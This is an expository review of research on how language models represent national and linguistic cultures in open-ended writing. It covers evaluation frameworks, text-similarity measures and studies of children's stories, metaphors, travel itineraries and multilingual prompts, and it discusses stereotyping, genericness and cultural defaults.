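# How language models represent cultures in what they write: evidence from open-ended answers, stories, travel itineraries and writing assistance

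## What it means to test culture in a model's writing

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. People in many countries use them to explain things, write stories, plan trips and draft messages, and a text that suits a reader in Ohio may not suit a reader in Lagos. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies such systems, have mostly examined this problem with quizzes and opinion surveys. They might ask a model what people in some region eat at a festival, or have it answer a question about values as a person from some country would. Fewer studies examine the explanations, stories, itineraries and drafts that models write.

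India's parliament shows why the two approaches can give different results. Its lower house is the Lok Sabha, or House of the People, and its upper house is the Rajya Sabha, or Council of States. A quiz can test whether a model can name them, but not whether it mentions them when an Indian reader asks what a legislature is, since an answer about the United States Senate and House of Representatives would also explain the idea. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) opens with this case, and in its example the model names the Indian houses once the prompt gives the reader's nationality. Other studies have found a gap between knowledge and use, where models answer the direct question correctly but get the same matter wrong, or leave it out, when they write freely.

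### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

The terms for the two approaches, intrinsic and extrinsic, come from a 1996 book by the computer scientists Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a talk by Sparck Jones, quotes their definition, in which intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective and extrinsic criteria relate to its function, meaning its role in what its users want to do. For a translation program, translation quality is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily a human editor can correct the output is an extrinsic one. Which criteria are intrinsic depends on what is being evaluated. If someone evaluates the program and the editor together, the speed of the finished translation becomes intrinsic, and its usefulness to a person scanning foreign literature becomes extrinsic.

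Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, argued that her field relied too heavily on scores that ignore the user, and summed up her advice as "Don't look at the system, look at its role". One of her examples was speech recognition, where developers scored transcripts by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words. But a person searching an archive of recordings depends on an index, which usually leaves out word order and small words such as "the", so many of the errors make no difference to the search.

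Testing a model's cultural competence with quiz or survey questions is intrinsic evaluation, while testing it on the kinds of stories and itineraries people request is extrinsic evaluation. Bhatt and Diaz, who brought these terms to the subject, knew of no earlier work on cultural competence in open-ended text generation.

What such an evaluation should look for depends on what cultural competence is. Many NLP papers cite the definition in *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome* (2004) by Darla Deardorff, a scholar of international education. Deardorff put three rounds of questions to a panel of experts to find a definition that they shared. Nineteen of twenty accepted "the ability to communicate effectively and appropriately in intercultural situations", based on a person's knowledge, skills and attitudes. The panel felt strongly that no single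 component, including knowledge, was enough. Following earlier work by Spitzberg, Deardorff considers behaviour appropriate if it avoids breaking rules that people value, and effective if it achieves aims that people value. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bouquet of white lilies for a Dutch colleague's graduation, which does provide a gift but is inappropriate because people in the Netherlands associate white lilies with mourning.

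Studies of language models use only part of this account. Bhatt and Diaz keep knowledge and skill but leave out self-awareness, which is hard to attribute to a program. Wu and colleagues include awareness, but define it by what the model does in a conversation. In one of their scenarios, a character proposes work on 27 April, a public holiday in the Netherlands called King's Day. The model shows awareness if it raises the problem without help, knowledge if it can name the holiday after a follow-up question about the date, and competent behaviour if it then reaches a plan that avoids the conflict. A model can fail to raise the problem but still name the holiday when asked about the date, so it can have knowledge that it doesn't use.

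Deardorff (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Assessing Intercultural Competence*, also observed that most of the 140 or more existing tests rely on self-report and so measure only half of intercultural competence, because only other people can say whether behaviour was appropriate. Other people also need to judge whether a model's text is appropriate. A program can count the Indian words in a story for an Indian child, but the child's parents are better placed to say whether the story feels authentic.

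### Proxies and cues

Nobody can measure culture directly, so each study measures a proxy for it. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers on the subject and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers defined it only implicitly, through the datasets they used. The survey sorts the proxies into two types. Demographic proxies pick out a group of people, for example by region, language or religion. Semantic proxies pick out a topic on which groups differ, such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. Any one study combines the two types, as when researchers examine festivals (a topic) in a particular country (a group). Region served as a proxy in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35 and both in 17.

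Nationality is a convenient proxy for culture because a researcher can write "for a Japanese kid" into a prompt and compare the result with statistics on Japan, but it hides differences within a country. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises NLP benchmarks for this, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and cites anthropologists who regard nation states as political constructions rather than natural cultural units. Bhatt and Diaz noticed the same problem in their generated stories, where the names typically belonged to each country's ethnic majority, so a good result for "India" may apply to only some Indians.

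A shared language hides differences between places. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico. These people differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available care. Language still carries cultural information by default, because every prompt is in some language but users often leave out their other circumstances.

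A city or town identifies a person's location more precisely than a country does. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024) drew on a database of about 150,000 inhabited places, which let it include villages that country-level work leaves out. But two residents of the same town may differ in religion, class or how long they have lived there. A personal name can hint at ethnicity, religion and gender at once, but it doesn't show where someone lives or grew up. A reader called Priya, for example, may have grown up in Chennai or in Chicago.

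*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of datasets and methods, cautions that such proxies capture different aspects of culture. A model that adapts well to the words "a Mexican reader" may therefore still do badly with a question in Mexican Spanish.

The prompt conveys the proxy through a cue. An explicit cue states the culture, as in "I live in Turkey". An implicit cue only suggests it, for example through dialect, the name of a shop or the choice of topic. Experimenters like explicit cues because they can change one word and keep the rest of the prompt fixed, but such cues make the test easier than many real requests. When a prompt contains no cue, the culture the model falls back on is its cultural default. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on how model outputs vary, reports several studies in which models' default values were closest to those of the United States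 and the English-speaking Protestant countries of Europe.

### Hofstede's layers and dimensions, and the World Values Survey

Many NLP studies take their view of culture from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. In *The concept of culture*, an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede compares culture to an onion with four layers. The outermost layer is symbols, which are words, gestures, clothes or objects that carry a meaning for insiders. The next layer is heroes, the real or imaginary people who serve as models for behaviour. The third is rituals, such as ways of greeting, which are not technically necessary but which members regard as essential. The core is values, which are strong preferences about what is decent or indecent, safe or dangerous. Hofstede says children acquire most of their values before the age of ten and seldom become able to discuss them.

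The outer layers are much easier to find in a text. If a story mentions a temple, a peacock and a boy named Raj, a program can count these symbols, but the count doesn't show whether the way Raj treats his grandmother reflects values that an Indian family would recognise. Hofstede adds that outsiders can observe symbols, heroes and rituals, but that their meaning lies in how insiders interpret them. Adilazuarda and colleagues take up a related distinction from anthropology between a thin description ("people of type X do Y") and a thick one, which includes the insiders' own explanation of what they do. Quiz questions about customs nearly always deal in thin descriptions.

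Hofstede also turned national culture into numbers. The data came from more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of the computer company IBM filled in across 40 countries. Hofstede first tried to compare individuals and found that the answers made more sense as country averages. The current version of the model gives each country a score from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

- power distance, which concerns how a society deals with human inequality
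- uncertainty avoidance, the level of stress about an unknown future
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity, by which Hofstede means the division of emotional roles between men and women
- long-term versus short-term orientation
- indulgence versus restraint, or how far people gratify the desire to enjoy life.

The World Values Survey covers similar topics with a far longer questionnaire. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and, according to Wu and colleagues, put 259 questions to over 129,000 people in 64 countries. One question is whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. NLP researchers use both sources in the same way. They represent each country as a list of numbers, six from Hofstede or 249 from the survey in Bhatt and Diaz's case, and treat the distance between two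 lists as the cultural distance between the two countries.

Critics have attacked Hofstede's dimensions as static and oversimplified, and Bhatt and Diaz accept that evaluations of language models inherit these flaws. Hofstede himself warned of a problem that is more serious for this use. The scores describe societies, and applying them to individuals is what sociologists call the ecological fallacy. Questions that correlate across countries usually do not correlate across people, and may even correlate in the opposite direction. A model that fits its explanation to a national average therefore treats the individual user as that average. The World Values Survey avoids some of this because it records individual answers, but many of its questions barely distinguish between countries. Wu and colleagues kept 24 of them and paired each only with countries where more than 80% of respondents agreed.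 *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) adds that a benchmark of national-value questionnaires can look cross-cultural while testing only a narrow part of culture.

### Four ways a text can fail

A text may be factually wrong. For example, an explanation for an Indian reader might call the President the head of the government, when in India the Prime Minister holds that position. Readers can check this in any reference work. Dhingra classifies such errors as hallucination, the usual word for content that sounds plausible but is incorrect or unsupported.

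Stereotyping is harder to identify, since every detail of a stereotyped text may be accurate. Bhatt and Diaz give the opening of a children's story for an Indian child, in which a boy named Raj lives in a small village and plays near a mango tree. India has many such villages, and one such story does no harm. But if most of a model's stories for Indian children began this way, they would largely leave out children in cities such as Mumbai and Delhi. Stereotyping in this sense is a property of a collection of texts more than of any single text, so a judge who reads only one story can easily miss it.

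The form of a statement doesn't show whether it is cultural knowledge or a stereotype either. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) consider datasets that researchers extract from online discussion, with entries of the form "in this group, people widely accept this belief". Their example is the word "pop" for fizzy drinks in the American Midwest. Whether Midwesterners say "pop" is a separate question from whether Americans believe they do. Online discussion records what people say about a group, which they can keep repeating after the group has changed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that work of this type primarily studies stereotypes. They think the data can still be useful, but that it leaves out whatever members of a culture never think to mention.

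Generic text has the opposite fault. A three-day plan that recommends a town's main square, local market and traditional food is not false or demeaning, but it would fit so many towns that a traveller learns nothing specific about this one.

Finally, a text can leave the culture out. An explanation of legislatures for an Indian reader that mentions only the United States Congress is accurate and specific, but it describes another country's legislature. Dhingra calls this erasure when it happens to groups of people, for example when prompts that name no group repeatedly produce text about the majority population. Omissions are easy to overlook because the judge has to think of something that is not in the text. Researchers who ask people from a culture to review stories give them a more detailed classification of misrepresentations than these four types.

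### Three measures of text

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, ranks words by how characteristic they are of one text among several. In its basic form, the score of a word is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose that a model has written stories for four countries and that a researcher pools each country's stories into one long text, as Bhatt and Diaz do. The Indian text might then give these scores:

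| Word | Count in the Indian text | Country texts with the word | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dosa | 5 | 1 of 4 | 5 × ln(4/1) | 6.93 |
| rice | 10 | 2 of 4 | 10 × ln(4/2) | 6.93 |
| market | 20 | 4 of 4 | 20 × ln(4/4) | 0 |

"Market" is the most common of the three words, but it scores zero because it appears everywhere. Bhagat and colleagues adapt the idea into a uniqueness score, the average rarity of the words in the responses for a place, and report that terms such as "dosa" rank high for India. The score is good at identifying generic text, but it can't distinguish an apt detail from a stereotype, since "temple" and "peacock" raise the score of an Indian story whether or not they belong in it. Some distinctive words also have no cultural content, such as "notably", which was among the most characteristic words for Germany in the answers about politics that Bhatt and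 Diaz studied.

The type-token ratio measures how varied a text's vocabulary is by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. The sentence "The old temple is near the market and the river" has ten words, of which eight are different, so its ratio is 0.8. If the sentence appears twice in a row, the ratio drops to 8/20, or 0.4. Longer texts tend to score lower because common words keep recurring, so comparing texts of different lengths can mislead.

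Cosine similarity compares the meanings of texts instead of their words. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is zero, so the similarity is too. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries or more. Researchers use the measure to detect homogenisation, the tendency of texts to become more alike.

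Comparing embeddings can miss cultural detail. In early experiments, Bhatt and Diaz found that embeddings hardly differed between answers that a human reader could tell apart. One reason was that the embedding software had replaced many culturally relevant words with a marker for unknown words. They also suspected that different words in the two answers conveyed much the same meaning. "Soccer" and "football" name the same game, so an embedding that treats them as equivalent is working as intended, but it hides the choice of word that a study of cultural adaptation is meant to measure.

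### Why these tasks

Bhatt and Diaz chose explanations and children's stories because both are common in records of chatbot requests and because they lie at opposite ends of the range from factual to creative. Explanations also provide a control, since an explanation of inertia should hardly change from one country to another, while an explanation of elections should. Bhagat and colleagues chose travel recommendations and stories set in a named place, both of which require geographical knowledge and seldom have a single right answer. In their analysis of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, 1.7% of queries were about travel recommendations and 1.5% were about story generation. These percentages are only a rough guide to present use, because users chose which conversations to share and the collection dates from ChatGPT's early period.

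Unlike the other tasks, writing assistance produces text that goes out under the user's own name, so a model's cultural default changes how the user sounds to others if it enters a letter or an essay. Dhingra cites evidence that people who wrote essays with models tuned to human preferences produced less varied texts than people who used untuned models.

### Whether a model should adapt at all

All of this assumes that readers want text to fit their culture, which is disputed. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research in which conversational systems without cultural awareness alienated users, who lost trust and in some cases stopped using the system. Zhou and colleagues, however, cite a survey of German dialect speakers as evidence that people may want software to understand their dialect but not to write in it. Bhatt and Diaz mention a study by Lucy and colleagues (2024) in which users had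 mixed reactions to automatic email replies that adapted to signs of their identity. Inferring more from a user's name or dialect also increases the risk of stereotyping them.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a tension between wanting a system to adapt and wanting it to be discerning about when to adapt. They think the field is far from building systems that are culturally competent in this full sense, and suggest localisation as a more modest goal for many current projects. In localisation, developers first name the application and the audience, then decide how much adaptation is right. A recipe app could offer ingredient substitutions for a given cuisine. A healthcare chatbot might do better to ask than to assume, and its developers might find that differences in medical literacy matter more than nationality. However, success in one application is weak evidence about another, so sensible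 substitutions in a recipe app reveal little about the stories that the same model would write for children.

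## Changing only the nationality in the prompt

A simple way to find out whether a cultural cue affects a model's writing is to send the same prompt many times and change only the cue. If the story for an Indian child differs from the story for a German child, neither the topic nor the rest of the wording can explain the difference. It could still be due to chance, because models choose words partly at random, so researchers also have to measure how much the answers to identical prompts vary. In 2024, Bhatt and Diaz set out this design for evaluating cultural competence. Later studies have mostly kept its structure and changed the task, the cue or the measurements.

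### The 2024 experiment

Bhatt and Diaz used two templates, "Explain {topic} to a/an {nationality} person in English" and "Write a children's story about {topic} for a/an {nationality} kid in English". They added "in English" because GPT-3.5 otherwise often answered in the country's main language, such as Spanish for a Mexican reader.

The 345 topics for explanation covered 13 categories, from biology and physics to politics and religion. Bhatt and Diaz took them from American test-preparation books, Indian school textbooks, Wikipedia and Britannica. The 35 story topics came from children's story websites and included values such as honesty, characters such as farm animals and places such as a school. Pairing every topic with each of 193 nationalities produced 66,585 prompts for explanations and 6,755 for stories.

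Six models from early 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Google's Gemma, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) answered each prompt five times. All except GPT-3.5 then did so again at a higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and the results were consistent. The collection contains about 3.7 million explanations and 370,000 stories. The explanations stopped at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they left out any local examples that a model would have given only after that point.

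### How much the texts vary

Bhatt and Diaz compared texts using word edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. "Raj played cricket after school" becomes "Tommy played baseball after school" with two replacements in five words, so the distance is 0.4. To calculate the variance for a topic, they squared and halved the distance for every ordered pair of nationalities, including each nationality paired with itself, and averaged the results. With only these two sentences, two of the four pairs give 0 and the other two give 0.08, so the variance is 0.04.

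For the control, they made the same calculation with the repeated answers for a single nationality. Variation between nationalities was higher than variation within them for all six models and both tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in all twelve cases. Stories varied more than explanations. The amount of variation depended more on the topic for explanations than for stories, as one would expect when the topics to explain include both elections and inertia.

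Word edit distance treats every word alike. Adding "in India" to an otherwise unchanged answer counts as a difference, and so does telling the same events in a new order. The first result shows that the nationality affected the models' answers, but not whether the changes were useful or superficial.

### Which words change

For the second result, Bhatt and Diaz used TF-IDF to find each country's most characteristic words and inspected the top 15 for a selection of countries. These are some of the words from GPT-3.5's lists:

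| Nationality | Stories | Explanations of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan | amir, zahra, rostam | wolesi, meshrano, jirga |
| British | oliver, sherwood, merlin | commons, lords, brexit |
| German | hans, gretchen, rübezahl | bundestag, totalitarian, notably |
| Nigerian | tunde, lagos, simba | apc, pdp, senators |

Most of the story words are first names, with some places, animals and figures from folklore. The Chinese list has "bao", which may be a steamed bun or a child's name. The political lists contain parliaments, parties and disputed issues, such as "gun" for the United States. Science topics produced no such lists.

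Bhatt and Diaz did not check whether the texts were correct, and a word list is not enough to judge that. "Simba" means lion in Swahili, which is spoken in East Africa, while Nigeria is in West Africa. The Wolesi Jirga and Meshrano Jirga were the two houses of Afghanistan's parliament, which has not sat since the Taliban took power in 2021, so an explanation that describes them in the present tense would be out of date. People who know the culture find many more problems when they read whole texts. In a study cited in *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), Indian annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of stories.

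### Do countries with similar values get similar texts?

Third, Bhatt and Diaz tested whether countries with similar values receive similar texts, as they expected if models adapt to a country's values. For each country, they ranked the others twice, once by how similar their texts were to that country's and once by how close their survey answers were. They measured text similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many of one text's short word sequences also occur in another. The survey data were Hofstede's scores for 94 countries and World Values Survey answers for 64.

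Kendall's rank correlation then measures how well two rankings agree. Bhatt and Diaz illustrate it with four nationalities, A to D, where A is the anchor. In order of text similarity to A, the others rank B, D, C. In order of closeness in values, they rank D, C, B. The calculation takes the three countries two at a time and checks whether both rankings put the same one nearer to A:

| Pair | Nearer to A in text | Nearer to A in values | Agreement |
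|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | D | no |
| C and D | D | D | yes |

The correlation is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Bhatt and Diaz used a variant called tau-c, which gives the same answer when there are no ties. They repeated the calculation with every country as the anchor and averaged the results for each topic.

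The correlations were close to zero. With Hofstede's dimensions, the median was slightly positive for every model and task except Gemma 2B's explanations, while with the World Values Survey, most correlations were slightly negative. All were statistically significant, but each average was based on thousands of pairs, so even a very small correlation can be significant. A correlation of 0.1 means that the rankings agree on 55% of pairs and disagree on 45%. The results did not divide simply between Western and other countries. In GPT-3.5's stories, the correlation was positive for Russia, China and Australia and negative for the United States and Canada.

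Bhatt and Diaz conclude from the second and third results that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of cultural competence do not correlate, but their data do not test this directly. An intrinsic measure scores a model, for example by how closely its answers to the World Values Survey match those of Nigerians. Bhatt and Diaz never gave the survey to their six models. They compared the models' texts with the answers of human respondents. A direct test would score each model both ways and check whether the models that answer most like Nigerians also write best for Nigerians. Lum and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in research on social bias. They found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and measures of longer texts such as bedtime stories, according to *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026).

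Shared wording is also weak evidence of shared values. The American, British and Canadian story lists all include "jack" and "lily", so stories for these countries overlap through English first names, whatever their people value. Two stories about honesty could teach the same lesson with hardly a phrase in common, and there is no reason to expect an explanation of inertia to reflect values at all. The third result supports a narrower claim, that similar survey answers in two countries barely predict whether a model will word its texts for them similarly. Bhatt and Diaz also suggest that a model could reproduce every country's survey answers and still write badly for the people who live there. That may well be true, but showing it would require testing the same model on both survey answers and writing.

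### New names in the same story

The word lists don't show whether anything else in a story changes. To find out, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, removed the distinctive words and examined what was left. They contrast templated localisation, in which a model puts local names and objects into a generic story, with holistic localisation, in which the culture also affects the plot, themes and values. They kept the earlier story prompt and the 193 nationalities but raised the number of topics to 125. Most of the new topics came from surveys of values, where cultures could be expected to differ. Five models wrote 120,625 stories each.

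The researchers first trained a classifier, a program that guesses the nationality from the story. For GPT-4o mini's stories, it scored 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random guessing would score 0.005. They then gradually masked the words most strongly associated with each nationality. Once they had masked the top 11% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, the figure was between 9% and 17%. Masking random words lowered the score more slowly.

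The classifier had learned from complete stories, however, so it may have relied on names and ignored subtler signs of nationality. The second part of the study suggests that some signs remained. Bhatt and colleagues measured the proportion of four-word sequences that two stories shared. After masking, GPT-4o mini's stories shared about 2.1% when the nationalities differed and 2.5% when they were the same. Two stories on a topic were therefore nearly as similar across countries as within one, though neither figure is high. The phrase "There lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. A school called something "Academy" or "Elementary" appeared in stories for 163. Its name was Maplewood for Canada and Hanbok, a traditional form of dress, for South Korea.

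Comparing phrases can't show whether stories share a plot, because a model can tell the same plot in different words. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, combined word counts with close reading. They asked GPT-4o mini to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, requesting a 1,500-word "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on. The stories contained the expected national symbols, such as fjords for Norway, but most had the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town where a minor problem threatens the community, then solves the problem by reviving a tradition, often through a festival. In one story for Ghana, young people neglect the old ways for their smartphones until the main character teaches them traditional dances. Some Indian stories instead begin with a character who wants to leave the village for an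 education, but many of these characters come back.

The American stories had this plot too, so the model didn't use it only for foreign countries. The study covers only one model, and the wording of the request may have contributed, since "a Norwegian story" suggests a story about being Norwegian. Still, two teams using different prompts and methods both found that names and symbols changed much more than the rest of the story. Counting culturally specific items would therefore overstate how culturally specific such stories are.

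### Deserts, dragons and clay pots

When models do vary the setting, they often choose a familiar one. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) specified the nationality of the person asking rather than the reader, with prompts of the form "I am a [nationality] father. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." The prompts also varied religion, ethnicity, the parent's role and the child's gender. The cues included 28 nationalities, and GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral produced 5,531 stories.

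Rooein and colleagues found that the presence of "carpet", "ancient" and "desert" in a story correlated with Middle Eastern nationalities in the prompt, "dragon" with Asian ones, and "forest" with European and American ones. The name Luna was typical of stories for Europe and both Americas. More than half of the stories for Egypt and Sudan took place in a desert, although most people in both countries live along or near the Nile. Overall, stories for non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family far more than those for Western children. Stories for Italian parents were the most varied, and those for Sri Lankan parents the least.

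The team also trained a program to tell from a story whether the prompt named a developed or a developing country. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. Rooein and colleagues see this as a sign of implicit bias, but the program may have relied on explicit clues. In a sample of 100 stories, 91 openings referred directly to the identity in the prompt. The researchers removed words such as "girl" and "boy" before the test, but they don't mention removing the names of countries.

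An earlier study, *CULTURE-GEN* (Huihan Li and others, 2024), used ordinary prompts to examine how models represent cultures around the world. Rooein and colleagues cite it as evidence that models' knowledge of cultures is uneven.

A model can rely on an authentic association so heavily that it leaves out all others. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like..." with a metaphor grounded in a particular culture. The prompt told the model to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes". They tested five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) under six conditions (the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil and a default with no culture specified). They ran each combination 20 times, which produced 600 metaphors. They then turned the metaphors into embeddings and measured the average distance (one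 minus cosine similarity) between metaphors in the same group.

The average distance for death in India was only 0.066, compared with 0.191 in the default condition. Seventeen of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and a judge who read only one of the 17 might well admire it. Most metaphors for death in China (0.076) were about a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an image from an old Chinese idiom. But naming a culture did not always narrow the range. Metaphors for success in India (0.221) were about as varied as the default ones (0.225) and drew on stepwells, handwoven cloth and musical training.

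Chang and colleagues also tested for a cultural default by comparing the metaphors written when the prompt named no culture (the default metaphors) with the American ones and with those of each other country. In six of the 20 comparisons, the default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones. In two they were significantly closer to the other country's (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom), and the remaining 12 showed no significant difference. Five of the six American results were strong, while both exceptions were near the significance threshold. These results suggest an American default for time and death in this one model, but not for family. However, the default metaphors contained few symbols of any particular culture. If the American ones also contained few, the two groups could be close for that reason alone.

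### Changing the language as well

All these studies used English. In *MAKIEval*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the language of the prompt separately from the country, with 13 languages and 19 countries and regions. They asked seven models for texts of about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as a person from Turkey having dinner. Other versions of the prompt gave only a typical first name or no cultural cue. The scenes covered food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport, and each model answered each prompt 500 times.

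GPT-4o mini picked out the dishes, books and other items in each text, and a program matched them to entries in Wikidata, an open database in which an item has the same identifier in every language. The researchers could therefore compare a Chinese text with a Turkish one without translating either. They calculated four measures:

- granularity, or how specific the items are (Kung Pao chicken is more specific than stir-fry)
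- diversity, the number of different items
- culture specificity, the share of items that Wikidata links to the country in the prompt
- culture consensus, the number of items that appear in both of two languages, divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose a model's English texts about dinner in Iran mention four dishes, its Persian texts mention four, and two dishes appear in both. The consensus is then 2/6, or 0.33. The models' actual averages ranged from 0.11 for Mistral 7B to 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B, so most items changed with the language even though the country stayed the same.

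The prompt's language also affected the content by itself. When a prompt named no country, the smaller Llama model tended to mention Chinese items in Chinese and Turkish items in Turkish. Naming the country usually raised culture specificity, and the gains were largest in English for nearly all countries and models. Diversity, however, was slightly higher on average in a country's own language than in English (26.5 different items against 23.6), with many exceptions. Even for the United States, English texts could lack variety, and in one set of 500 about an American and a book, the book was *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times.

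Culture specificity is an imperfect measure of quality. A text in which a Korean office worker eats pizza lowers a model's score, even though Koreans do eat pizza, and a model that gave every Korean character kimchi would score very well. Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also reporting diversity.

Findings about stereotypes may not carry over between languages either. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the bedtime-story design to eight languages and 27 nationalities, with about 350,000 stories from three small open models. Its reported results mostly concern gender and social class. For Qwen 3 8B, the differences between stories about girls and boys were similar in most languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences in English had little in common with those in several other languages, and were sometimes closer to the reverse of them.

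### More recent models

Two papers from autumn 2026 include newer models, but neither is mainly about nationality and cultural content. *CuBEs* (2026) measures how behaviours such as political bias change when a prompt has a cultural framing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average political bias score was 8.78 without such a framing and 2.72 across twelve cultures, where higher scores mean more bias. Recent models thus still react to cultural cues, but these scores don't measure how well the models represent a culture.

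Muthukumarana and colleagues analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt named one of 35 countries as the family's origin, and the main comparison was between stories for a daughter and stories for a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as initiative and achievement, and 6.7% fewer about communion, meaning warmth and care for others. The direction was the same for all 35 countries, but the difference in agency was almost zero for the Philippines and largest for Iran.

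Their most useful result for studies of culture is a check on word counting, the method behind much of the evidence from this design. Three people read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair showed more of qualities such as agency and warmth. The readers agreed well with one another. Their judgements matched the word counts fairly well for communion, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlations for agency (0.25), emphasis on family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero. An AI judge, which the paper calls GPT Astra-6, also agreed only weakly with the readers. The three readers were young Sri Lankan engineers, so people elsewhere might have judged the stories differently.

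## Travel itineraries and place-based stories compared across countries

A plan for three days in a particular town needs the names of real places, while a children's story can work with little more than a few local first names. If a model's training data contain little about the town, the model may give generic advice or make something up. Travel requests therefore give a fairly direct comparison of how well models serve different countries, and recent audits have also checked whether the recommended places exist.

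### Travel advice and stories for 4,000 places

Bhagat and colleagues sampled places with more than 1,000 inhabitants from GeoNames, a community-run geographical database. Each sample had up to 25 places per country, about 4,000 in 190 countries, and they averaged their results over three samples. For each place they used two travel prompts, such as "Help me plan a 3-day trip to [LOCATION]", and four prompts for stories about a local person or family, someone with a given job, a childhood and a typical day. Five models (GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3) produced about 100,000 pieces of travel advice and 200,000 stories.

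Finding local people to judge the texts in every region would have been very hard, so the researchers chose measures that software could compute. They calculated the uniqueness score and the type-token ratio, and counted place names with a program that tags the names of towns, natural features and buildings. They also used GPT-4 to label whether each story expressed joy, hardship or sadness.

Across five models, travel advice for Sub-Saharan Africa was between 37% (Mistral 7B) and 43% (GPT-4) less unique than advice for North America. Stories set in North America contained about twice as many place names as those set in Sub-Saharan Africa. Hardship appeared in 47% of the Sub-Saharan African stories and 20% of the North American ones. India, Italy, Japan and the United States consistently had some of the highest uniqueness scores, although India is much poorer than the other three.

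### What the uniqueness score rewards

For each word, Bhagat and colleagues divided the total number of responses by the number that contain that word. A response's score is the average of this figure over all its words, leaving out very common ones such as "the". Unlike standard TF-IDF, the formula has no logarithm, so a single rare word can dominate the score.

Suppose one of 10,000 responses has 100 words. If 99 of these words each occur in 1,000 responses, each scores 10. If the last word occurs nowhere else, it scores 10,000, and the average for the response rises from about 10 to 109.9. With logarithms, the same word would raise the average only from 2.30 to 2.37.

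Two of the paper's examples show the effect. GPT-4's account of an ordinary day in Râchaïya el Ouadi, Lebanon, scored 24, while its account of a day in Marino, Italy, scored 1,296. The Italian text has more local detail, including the town's wine and several Roman dishes. But the Lebanese text mentions Mount Hermon, za'atar and a citadel that played a part in the country's independence, so the 54-fold gap in scores overstates the difference. The two texts also follow the same outline, and both open with the sunrise, continue with a call to prayer or church bells and the smell of baking, pass through the town square and end in the evening with praise for tradition. The score doesn't measure this similarity. Other researchers found a similar reuse of plots in stories for different nationalities.

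Part of the regional gap may also come from the sampling. Sub-Saharan Africa has more than 40 countries, so a word that suits the whole region, such as "savanna", could appear in responses for about 1,000 of the sampled places. A word that suits only the United States and Canada could appear for at most 50 places, so it would count as far rarer even if models used it as often for each place.

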